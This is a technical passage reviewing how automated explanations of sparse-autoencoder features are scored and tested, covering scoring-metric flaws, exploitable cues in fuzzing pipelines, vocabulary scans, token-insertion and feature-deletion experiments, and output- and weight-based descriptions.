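Doubling the number of positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 when $p$ is 10%, but by only 0.0005 when $p$ is 0.1%, which is too small a drop to pass the test. In both cases, precision falls from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and Pearson correlation to about 0.7. Removing half of the labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any $p$. For a rare feature, balanced accuracy therefore falls hundreds of times as much for an explanation that covers half of what it should as for one that covers twice what it should. In Oikarinen and colleagues' idealised tests, every measure except recall responded to the extra labels when units were active on more than 10% of inputs.

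Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 wouldn't solve the problem on a balanced test set. For the unit with $p$ at 0.1%, F1 drops to 0.67 on the whole corpus but stays above 0.999 on a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs. The sample has to keep the natural proportions, or the researcher has to reweight it. Pearson correlation has the same weakness. In the table, it passes on the full data but fails on 25 top and 25 random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues measured low F1 for OpenAI explanations with high simulation scores.

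Random extra labels may seem artificial, but the results were almost the same when the team used real broader categories.

A measure that fails these tests can still be useful. The team also tested whether the measures scored correct explanations higher than incorrect ones on units with known meanings, such as output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, Pearson correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. Balanced accuracy did nearly as well as F1 here, probably because most of the incorrect explanations named different concepts instead of broader versions of the right one. Correlation on top-and-random inputs scored only 0.66.

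### Rules that only look at the marks

The way the software builds a test can also give away the answers. Chen looked for such cues in four public pipelines, using rules based only on how each test item was built, not on the explanation or the words in the passage.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs for GPT-2 Small have 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no activations to mark, so the software marks $n$ randomly chosen tokens, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens per activating passage, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% cut-off, so inactive passages get more marks on average (3.6) than activating passages (1.9).

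The **count rule** answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly $n$ marks. On 1,001 runs covering 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code. The rebuilt version reproduced the order of the passages in every stored run, which is good evidence that the marks are right.

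The count rule has an advantage over the language models because Chen gives it $n$. A version without $n$ answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the highest count in the run. This version scored 0.905, and then 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. On Gemma 2 2B, the rule with $n$ scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but 27 runs were too few to tell whether the version without $n$ also beat the language models.

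On Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages, the **centre rule** answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Neuronpedia cuts these passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91% of the activating passages peak on the ninth token. Part of this accuracy comes from a fixed random seed, which puts the marks on inactive passages in the same places every time and almost never in the centre. With random positions the rule would score 0.880. It scores only 0.552 on the Gemma runs, where the passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere.

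EleutherAI's current pipeline no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages. A rule based on that position scores 0.978.

None of these cues involves token frequency. The rules would score the same if someone replaced every word in the finished passages with nonsense. They show that a high fuzzing score is possible without the explanation, which limits what we can conclude from a score's level, but they aren't evidence that common words inflate scores.

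### Choosing the passage and choosing the token

Simulation scores have a related problem. OpenAI's test sets mix top-activating passages with random ones, so a simulator gains some correlation just by predicting higher activations throughout the top passages. Chen calculates the most that any prediction can score if it gives every token in a passage the same value:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the passage averages}}{\text{variance of all token activations}}}$$

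Longer passages have more weight in the variance of the averages. The calculation is the same as the one for the token look-up table's limit, with passages in place of tokens.

On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A simulator would need to know each passage's true average activation to reach 0.288 this way. But OpenAI's published files list the five top passages first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so the 0.227 is evidence about the data but not about how GPT-4 got its score.

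The full correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = \eta\hat\eta\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

The within-passage correlation, $r_w$, measures whether the simulator picks out the right tokens after subtracting each passage's average. The between-passage correlation, $r_b$, measures whether it gives the right passages higher averages. The term $\hat\eta$ is the same ratio as $\eta$, calculated from the predictions.

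An explanation such as "passages about geography" can earn only between-passage credit, because it doesn't specify which tokens activate the feature. Chen doesn't consider this credit a flaw, since identifying the right passages is an achievement. But a single combined score can't show whether the explanation also identifies the right tokens.

Knowing only which passages are active gives a higher correlation when the passages are shorter. Suppose a feature is on at two tokens in each of five passages and off throughout the other five. The correlation is 0.13 if each passage has 64 tokens, and 0.25 if each has 17.

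The split can change how one reads a comparison. Jev, the newer simulator that scored 0.197 on these neurons, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Most of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from differences between passages (0.027) rather than within them (0.010).

### Evidence that scorers do use the explanation

In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, randomly assigned explanations scored close to chance. This suggests that the language models didn't rely heavily on the marks, because if they had, they would have scored well with any explanation.

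Chen checked the stored answers for signs that the scorers used the cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Such passages may simply be harder to judge, but the difference for Llama 3.1 70B was under four points, within sampling error. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

In a more direct test, Chen removed the cues by giving each inactive passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length. This reduced the scores of both the count rule and the centre rule to about 0.5. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, the only original scorer Chen reran, changed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, and its replacement, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the cues. Neither result suggests that the marks had been raising these models' scores.

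Chen also built a cleaner simulation test for 49 GPT-2 features. Each feature had about ten 64-token passages, half random and half cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out tokens within passages. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information that both models can use.

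Rankings of features also seem fairly robust. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new ones. Chen's test found no harm to the rankings, but this is weak evidence because the test also found none when Chen deliberately added a position cue to some of the data. That cue barely changed the ranking, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a serious distortion.

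The evidence on comparisons between dictionaries is even weaker. Removing the mark cues changed the gap between two Gemma dictionaries by only 0.004. But Chen's rerun hadn't reproduced the published gap of 0.03 in favour of the larger dictionary, and its own estimate slightly favoured the smaller one.

Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Adding the score for a shuffled explanation would be at least as useful, since the difference between it and the original score directly measures how much the scorer gained from reading the right explanation.

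### Repeating a benchmark score

Researchers often average these scores over many features to compare whole dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the version in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. This version is a form of detection, so its passages have no marks to count. Five runs on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary, each with 1,000 randomly chosen features, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that the scores of two dictionaries, each tested once, must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

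This is compatible with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found, because averaging 1,000 features cancels most of the noise from individual features. If the features are independent, a standard deviation of 0.004 for the average corresponds to about 0.13 for a single feature. Some of that variation comes from drawing different features in each run. With the same 1,000 features every time, the single-feature standard deviation falls to about 0.06.

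A repeatable score may still be poor at telling SAEs apart. Chanin trained four clearly different SAEs and compared the spread of their scores with the fluctuations during each one's training. The ratio was 1.8 for the automated interpretability score and 14.2 for reconstruction error. Chanin considers picking the best SAE from a single checkpoint roughly a coin flip when the ratio is below 2. The interpretability score did rise during training. Chanin couldn't check whether it tracks an SAE's true quality, because the artificial features used for that test have no meaning for an explanation to describe.

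Chanin also replaced a dictionary's weights with random ones, keeping the average number of active features the same, which lowered the score from 0.790 to 0.694. The 0.694 is hard to interpret because the score only measures how often the scorer's answers match the true activations. If the feature were inactive on 70% of the test passages, a scorer that always answered "no" would get 0.7.

Shuffling the decoder vectors among the features left the detection score at 0.790. The shuffle changes what each feature adds to the model's activity but not when the feature is active, and detection depends only on when it is active. A dictionary could therefore get the same detection score whether or not its features affect the model's output as their explanations suggest.

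## Inserting tokens and deleting features

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores come from existing text, so they can't show how a feature responds to a token that the text lacks, or whether later parts of the model use the feature. Researchers can test the first by inserting a chosen token and seeing whether the feature activates, and the second by deleting the feature while the model is running and seeing how its predictions change.

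### Scanning the vocabulary

The most thorough way to insert tokens is to try every one. Liu and colleagues built this exhaustive scan into DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), a language-model agent from September 2026 that describes SAE features, tests its descriptions and revises them. For Gemma 2 2B, the scan places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the vocabulary directly after the special marker that opens a text, runs the model on this two-token input and records the feature's activation.

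Every token gets one trial, so its frequency doesn't affect the result. One scan covers 511,988 positions, about a ninth as many as Neuronpedia's corpus run.

For feature 1830, the scan found tokens that the corpus examples had not shown. The feature's label is about "the", which dominates its 45 stored passages. The 22 tokens from the scan include "InThe" (activation 40.25), "inthe" (29.00) and the Italian "Nei" (21.75), "Nella" (17.75) and "Nel" (15.25), which all mean "in the". Others are related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feature responds to a multilingual pattern for expressing location.

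The word "the" can't be one of the 22 tokens, because none of them appears in the stored passages. So the feature doesn't respond to "the" straight after the opening marker, but often does in running text. The simplest explanation is that it responds to the combination "in the". English normally needs two tokens for this, so the activation would fall on "the", and that word would recur in the explainer's examples. Italian can express the combination in one token, so a scan can find it. If this is right, the label gives a correct token but omits its context. Comparing "in the" with "of the" would be an easy way to test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

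DAFI's most specific description of the feature covered only the Italian words, and it got a perfect input score. To calculate this score, a language model writes some prompts that fit the description and others that are similar but fall outside it:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

Here $A$ is the share of prompts fitting the description that activate the feature, and $B$ is the share of prompts outside it that don't activate the feature. $A$ tests only inputs that the description covers, and $B$ can reveal an omission only if the language model writes a prompt containing the omitted input. A description can therefore get a perfect score even if, like the scan-based label, it leaves out the English word that dominates the stored passages. The corpus-based label missed the Italian instead.

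A feature in layer 6 is a more straightforward success. Its strongest token in an earlier scan was "endforeach", a PHP keyword that doesn't appear in the feature's stored examples. The team tried six short contexts, and "endforeach" ranked first in five and second in the other, with activations between 23 and 33.

### Features that need more than one token

Feature 3450, in the same layer as 1830, was inactive on all 255,994 tokens. When DAFI put "Despite" before each token and scanned again, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" (9.75), "flawless" (9.06), "manageable" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to a good quality that the sentence is about to discount.

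A scan covers every token but almost no contexts. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 65 billion inputs, so the agent has to guess which contexts are worth testing. Without the right guess, feature 3450 would seem never to activate.

In a test on 100 features, DAFI triggered follow-up scans for only five. Including those scans, a single feature required an average of about 595,000 token positions, 87% fewer than Neuronpedia's corpus run. But all 100 features together required 8.8 million positions, 86% more than the corpus run, because one pass through a corpus records every feature.

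The same test compared descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's passages with those that started from a scan. The table gives percentages before and after revision.

| Starting evidence | Fitting prompts that activate | Outside prompts that don't | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia passages | 83.8 → 91.6 | 80.4 → 91.2 | 82.1 → 91.4 |
| Vocabulary scan | 68.2 → 84.8 | 77.8 → 92.6 | 72.7 → 88.5 |

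Corpus evidence did slightly better on average, and its final lead comes entirely from the fitting prompts. One likely reason is that a token that activates a feature right after the opening marker may not activate it in the middle of a sentence. The gap was wider before revision, at 9.4 points. The pre-revision scores may be the fairer comparison, because DAFI used the score to decide what to revise and which version to keep.

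The result is weak evidence of how much token frequency distorts explanations. A label distorted by frequency tends to omit tokens that are rare in the corpus, and this score hardly penalises omissions.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary passages

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds tokens to full passages. It examines features that are said to detect reasoning because they activate more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Researchers usually find such features by comparing two corpora, which creates a separate frequency problem.

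Suppose "wait" fills 1% of positions in reasoning text and 0.05% in other text, and a feature is equally active on every "wait" and on nothing else. The feature would activate in 47% of 64-token passages from the reasoning corpus and 3% of those from the other corpus. The study ranks features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. This feature's $d$ would be about 1.2. The study's top 100 candidates averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and reasoning corpus, so a single-word detector would have ranked above a typical candidate.

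#### How the insertion test worked

For each candidate feature, the researchers ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning corpus. They then inserted three of the top ten into 64-token passages from the Pile, at the start, spread through the text or in place of existing words. In other versions, they inserted short sequences of tokens, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest effect size ($d$) from eight insertion methods. They classed a feature as "token-driven" if $d$ was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was at least 0.5 and "weakly" token-driven if it was at least 0.2.

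In the 14 main comparisons, which used two Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, 45–90% of candidates reached at least the weakest category. The abstract describes these features as activating after the insertion, which overstates the effect in the weakest category. If activations follow a normal distribution, a feature with a $d$ of 0.2 activates more strongly on an altered passage than on an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. An average of 44% of candidates reached 0.8, with a range of 23–66%. On the older Gemma 2 models, 43–56% reached the weakest category and no more than 8% reached the strongest.

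Sampling error is only about 0.06 with 500 passages in each group, so it can't explain these effects. But the comparison has no passages with random tokens inserted, so some of the change may come from disrupting the text. The paper compares methods only on Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, where inserting tokens at the start was the best method for 70% of features.

In that setting, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 found on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 found on reasoning text. A few strongly affected features must account for much of the match between the averages.

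#### Token concentration

The study also measured how much of each candidate feature's total activation fell on its 30 top tokens, and counted the feature as highly dependent on tokens if the share was over half. This was true of 30–52% of candidates when the reasoning corpus was a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 63–78% when it was general questions. The two corpora also produced mostly different candidates. On Gemma 3, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were on both lists.

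Like token entropy, this measure depends on token frequency, and it didn't predict the insertion results. Average concentration was lowest, at 0.40, for Gemma 3 4B at layer 17 on mathematics, yet 90% of the candidates there responded to inserted tokens. If a feature responds to any of several hundred words, its activation can be widely spread even if one of those words is enough to activate it.

Another test covered 248 features that didn't respond to insertion. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrased reasoning text in ways meant to keep it inactive. None of the features met the study's definition of a reasoning feature. One activated on words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, but also on instructions for packing china.

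These counterexamples are good evidence against labelling features simply as "reasoning". The paraphrases are weaker evidence, since some summarise a solution instead of working through it. The paper also acknowledges that a feature could respond to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning.

### How many features a single token can activate

*Tokenized SAEs* had already run a scan with an opening marker on GPT-2 Small. At layer 8 of a widely used set of SAEs, 76% of features activated on at least one single token.

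This doesn't mean that 76% of the features detect particular words. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a feature active on a random 0.1% of them would still activate on about 50. The paper's other test, predicting which tokens would activate each feature, is more informative. Among features that a single token could activate, the prediction matched the strongest token 39% of the time and at least one activating token 66% of the time.

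The remaining 24% seem to need a longer context. A minority of the layer's features didn't respond even to the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and the researchers found these more semantically interesting.

The paper attributes the large number of token features to how often short sequences recur in the SAE's training text. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias with invented features. Consistent with this explanation, the SAE reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. When the researchers gave the SAE a stored vector for each token, fewer than 5% of its features activated on any single token.

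This change is good evidence that token features depend partly on how researchers train the SAE. The original labels can still be true, because the model's activations do contain information about the current token. In a blind comparison of 20 features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The paper describes these ratings as preliminary because the samples were small.

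### When a token-level explanation is true of the model

The explanation "the word 'Manhattan'" predicts that the feature will activate wherever "Manhattan" appears and nowhere else. Insertion experiments can test both predictions. Someone might also take the explanation to mean that the model uses the feature to represent Manhattan, but testing that requires changing the feature.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, from July 2026, deletes features that appear to represent a single token. If a feature has activation $f_i$ and decoder vector $w_i$, the researchers replace the model's activation vector $x$ with

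$$x' = x - f_i\,w_i$$

and let the model continue. They then measure the change in the logit of the feature's token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They average this change over the positions where the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text.

For this experiment, the team chose features whose decoder vector was close to one token's embedding and much less close to any other token's. Because this selection was based on weights, the probing corpus had no direct influence on which token each feature was supposed to represent.

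In 178 of 208 layers, deleting these features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting comparable control features did. The table's last column shows how often the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value when the researchers read a prediction directly from the same layer.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Rank roughly preserved |
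|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

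Most of these changes are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%, while Llama's drop of 0.3744 lowers them by 31%. "Necessary" is therefore a strong word for a typical feature's contribution to its token's logit.

The effect also depends on depth. Deleting features in the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers lowered the logit by 0.18 to 0.26 on average, 13 to 30 times as much as in the first quarter. Deleting features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more.

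#### What the logit measures

At the position of "Manhattan", the model predicts the next token, so the experiment measures whether the feature makes a second "Manhattan" more likely immediately after the first. If the model used the feature to predict "Beach" instead, the experiment could miss this effect.

How the researchers chose the features may also explain part of the drop. Gemma models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so subtracting a vector that points towards a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit, whatever else the feature does.

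The researchers checked for this with control features whose decoder vectors were about as close to the token's embedding as those of the single-token features. Across five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the median change was +0.00004 for the controls and −0.0032 for the single-token features. However, they found only 315 such controls for 590 features. A broader comparison used the closest available controls, and the single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases. In layer 1 of Llama, though, the controls also lowered the logit by 1.3, and the single-token features by 1.9. The choice of features seems to explain some but not all of the effect.

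#### Differences between SAE families

According to the abstract, the SAE families behave differently on the same base model, with LlamaScope features easier to replace than the others. But the main results cover LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the other two families in the table only on Gemma, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs.

In 627 matched pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features from the same models, deleting the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as deleting the GemmaScope feature, but the token was about equally likely to keep its rank. The activation function doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a controlled comparison of two activation functions at one layer found an effect in the opposite direction. Other aspects of training remain possible causes.

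Agreement also varied with the kind of token. On Gemma 2 2B, the two families affected a similar number of later layers for 93% of pairs representing code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of those representing function words. At layer 22, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 in one family and 2.72 in the other. The paper suggests that function words are common enough for several features to represent them jointly. For these words, an accurate token label is especially unreliable for predicting what deleting the feature will do.

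### Which tokens get features of their own

The same study ranked the tokens of single-token features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by frequency, this time using activations to identify the features. The last column below is calculated from the 331 single-token features in that layer.

| Token's frequency rank | Single-token features | Other features | Single-token features per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
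| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 0.2 |

The paper calls the middle frequency range a "Goldilocks zone", where tokens are common enough to get their own feature but not so common that the model relies on context to represent them. Single-token features are 2.5 times as likely as other features to fall in this range. But the range also has nine times as many tokens as the thousand most common. Per token, the two groups have nearly the same number of single-token features, and the top thousand account for only about 19 of these features, too few to establish a difference. Rare tokens differ clearly, as they are about a tenth as likely to have a single-token feature.

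The comparison with other features is more useful for reading labels. If the "other features" are the rest of the layer's 24,576, then about 5,000 features respond most strongly to one of the thousand most common tokens, and only about 0.4% of those are single-token features, compared with about 3% in the middle range. This is another reason to check labels that name only a very common word.

The selection rule may exaggerate this difference. It requires the second-highest activation to be at least 30% below the highest. If the two activations come from separate occurrences of the same token, as another part of the rule suggests, a common token will rarely qualify, because it has so many chances to produce two similarly high values. The rule would then reject the hypothetical feature that was active on almost every "the", because its top two activations among 250,000 occurrences would differ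 by only about 3%.

### Descriptions based on a feature's output

Another way to reduce the influence of the probing corpus is to describe how a feature affects the model's output instead of what activates the feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues proposed two such methods in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the model's output table to score every token, then lists the highest-scoring ones. Token Change amplifies the feature while the model runs and lists the tokens whose probabilities change most.

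Vocabulary projection needs no text and includes each token once, so corpus frequency can't determine which tokens reach the explainer. However, Liu and colleagues found that the projection is an unreliable guide to a feature's effect on the output. In early layers, the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, while in later layers they come closer to its effect.

DAFI amplifies a feature in passages that already activate it and records which tokens become more or less likely. A description's output score is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens it covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that became less likely. DAFI's output score averaged 66.7% on 100 features, compared with 27.8% for Token Change. Most of this lead probably comes from revision, since DAFI could use the score to improve its descriptions over up to ten rounds. Before revision,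 its average on a larger set of 250 features was 32.5%.

Of those 250 features, 215 had descriptions that passed for both input and output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the 215, including 63.7% where the meanings were related. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The other 7% had descriptions with no clear connection, as with a first-layer feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

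The exact percentage depends on how broadly one defines a meaning, since tourism and tourist destinations could count as the same topic. A language model classified the features, with some review by the researchers. When two researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70%. Even so, the examples show that an accurate description of a feature's input can be a poor description of its output. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they intervened on neurons, where explanations based on activations were a poor guide to causal effects.

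An output description therefore can't replace a distorted input description. Knowing that a feature promotes "whilst" wouldn't help anyone guess that "progress" activates it. The combination still helped Liu and colleagues choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. Their selection scored 23% higher than using no filter on a measure that combines steering quality with the number of features kept.

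### Descriptions based on weights

Researchers can also look for interpretable directions in a model's weights without running the model on any text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which does this for neurons. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the model's unembedding matrix to get one logit per token, then measures how strongly a few tokens stand out from the rest.

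The measure is kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens had the same high logit and the rest had zero, the kurtosis would be about 5,100. With 5,000 such tokens, it would be about 49. How often those tokens appear in text does not affect the kurtosis.

A neuron that responds to several concepts may have low kurtosis because they are mixed together. ROTATE starts from its weight vector $w$ and searches for a nearby direction $v$ whose logits $z$ have higher kurtosis, by minimising

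$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

The first term rewards a direction in which a few tokens stand out, the second keeps the direction close to the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The software then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels.

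When every token has equal weight, rare tokens can distort this method much as common ones distort a search for activating examples. Some tokens appeared so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme values, and the search tends to select them for no meaningful reason. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore mask known tokens of this kind.

In the next step, the method gives the explainer each channel's top 50 tokens and its top-activating passages from a 2-million-token sample of the Pile. Token frequency can therefore still affect the channels' descriptions, although it can't affect the channels themselves through the probing corpus.

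#### How well the descriptions worked

To test a description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. Depending on the model and layer, 46–71% of channels passed, compared with 33–49% of the SAE features that best matched the same neurons and 17–25% for a random baseline.

The team also combined the channels into full descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and had another model choose which description better explained an activating passage. ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons against descriptions written from top-activating passages and refined by simulation, when tested on passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation. Its advantage over a method that combined passages with vocabulary projection nearly disappeared on the top 100 passages. This fits the earlier evidence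 that explanations based on the strongest activations miss what a unit does at lower activations.

The SAE comparison also gives a rough idea of what vocabulary evidence adds when the features stay the same. One set of descriptions came from Neuronpedia, where the explainer saw only top-activating passages. For the other set, the explainer also saw the top tokens from vocabulary projection. The second set passed the activation test slightly more often, by 1 to 5 percentage points across four layers. But it did worse in all four layers, by 1 to 7 points, in a separate test where a judge had to match activating passages to descriptions. The two sets also used different prompts and passages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary evidence, but it gives little reason to expect that adding such evidence alone would make descriptions much better.
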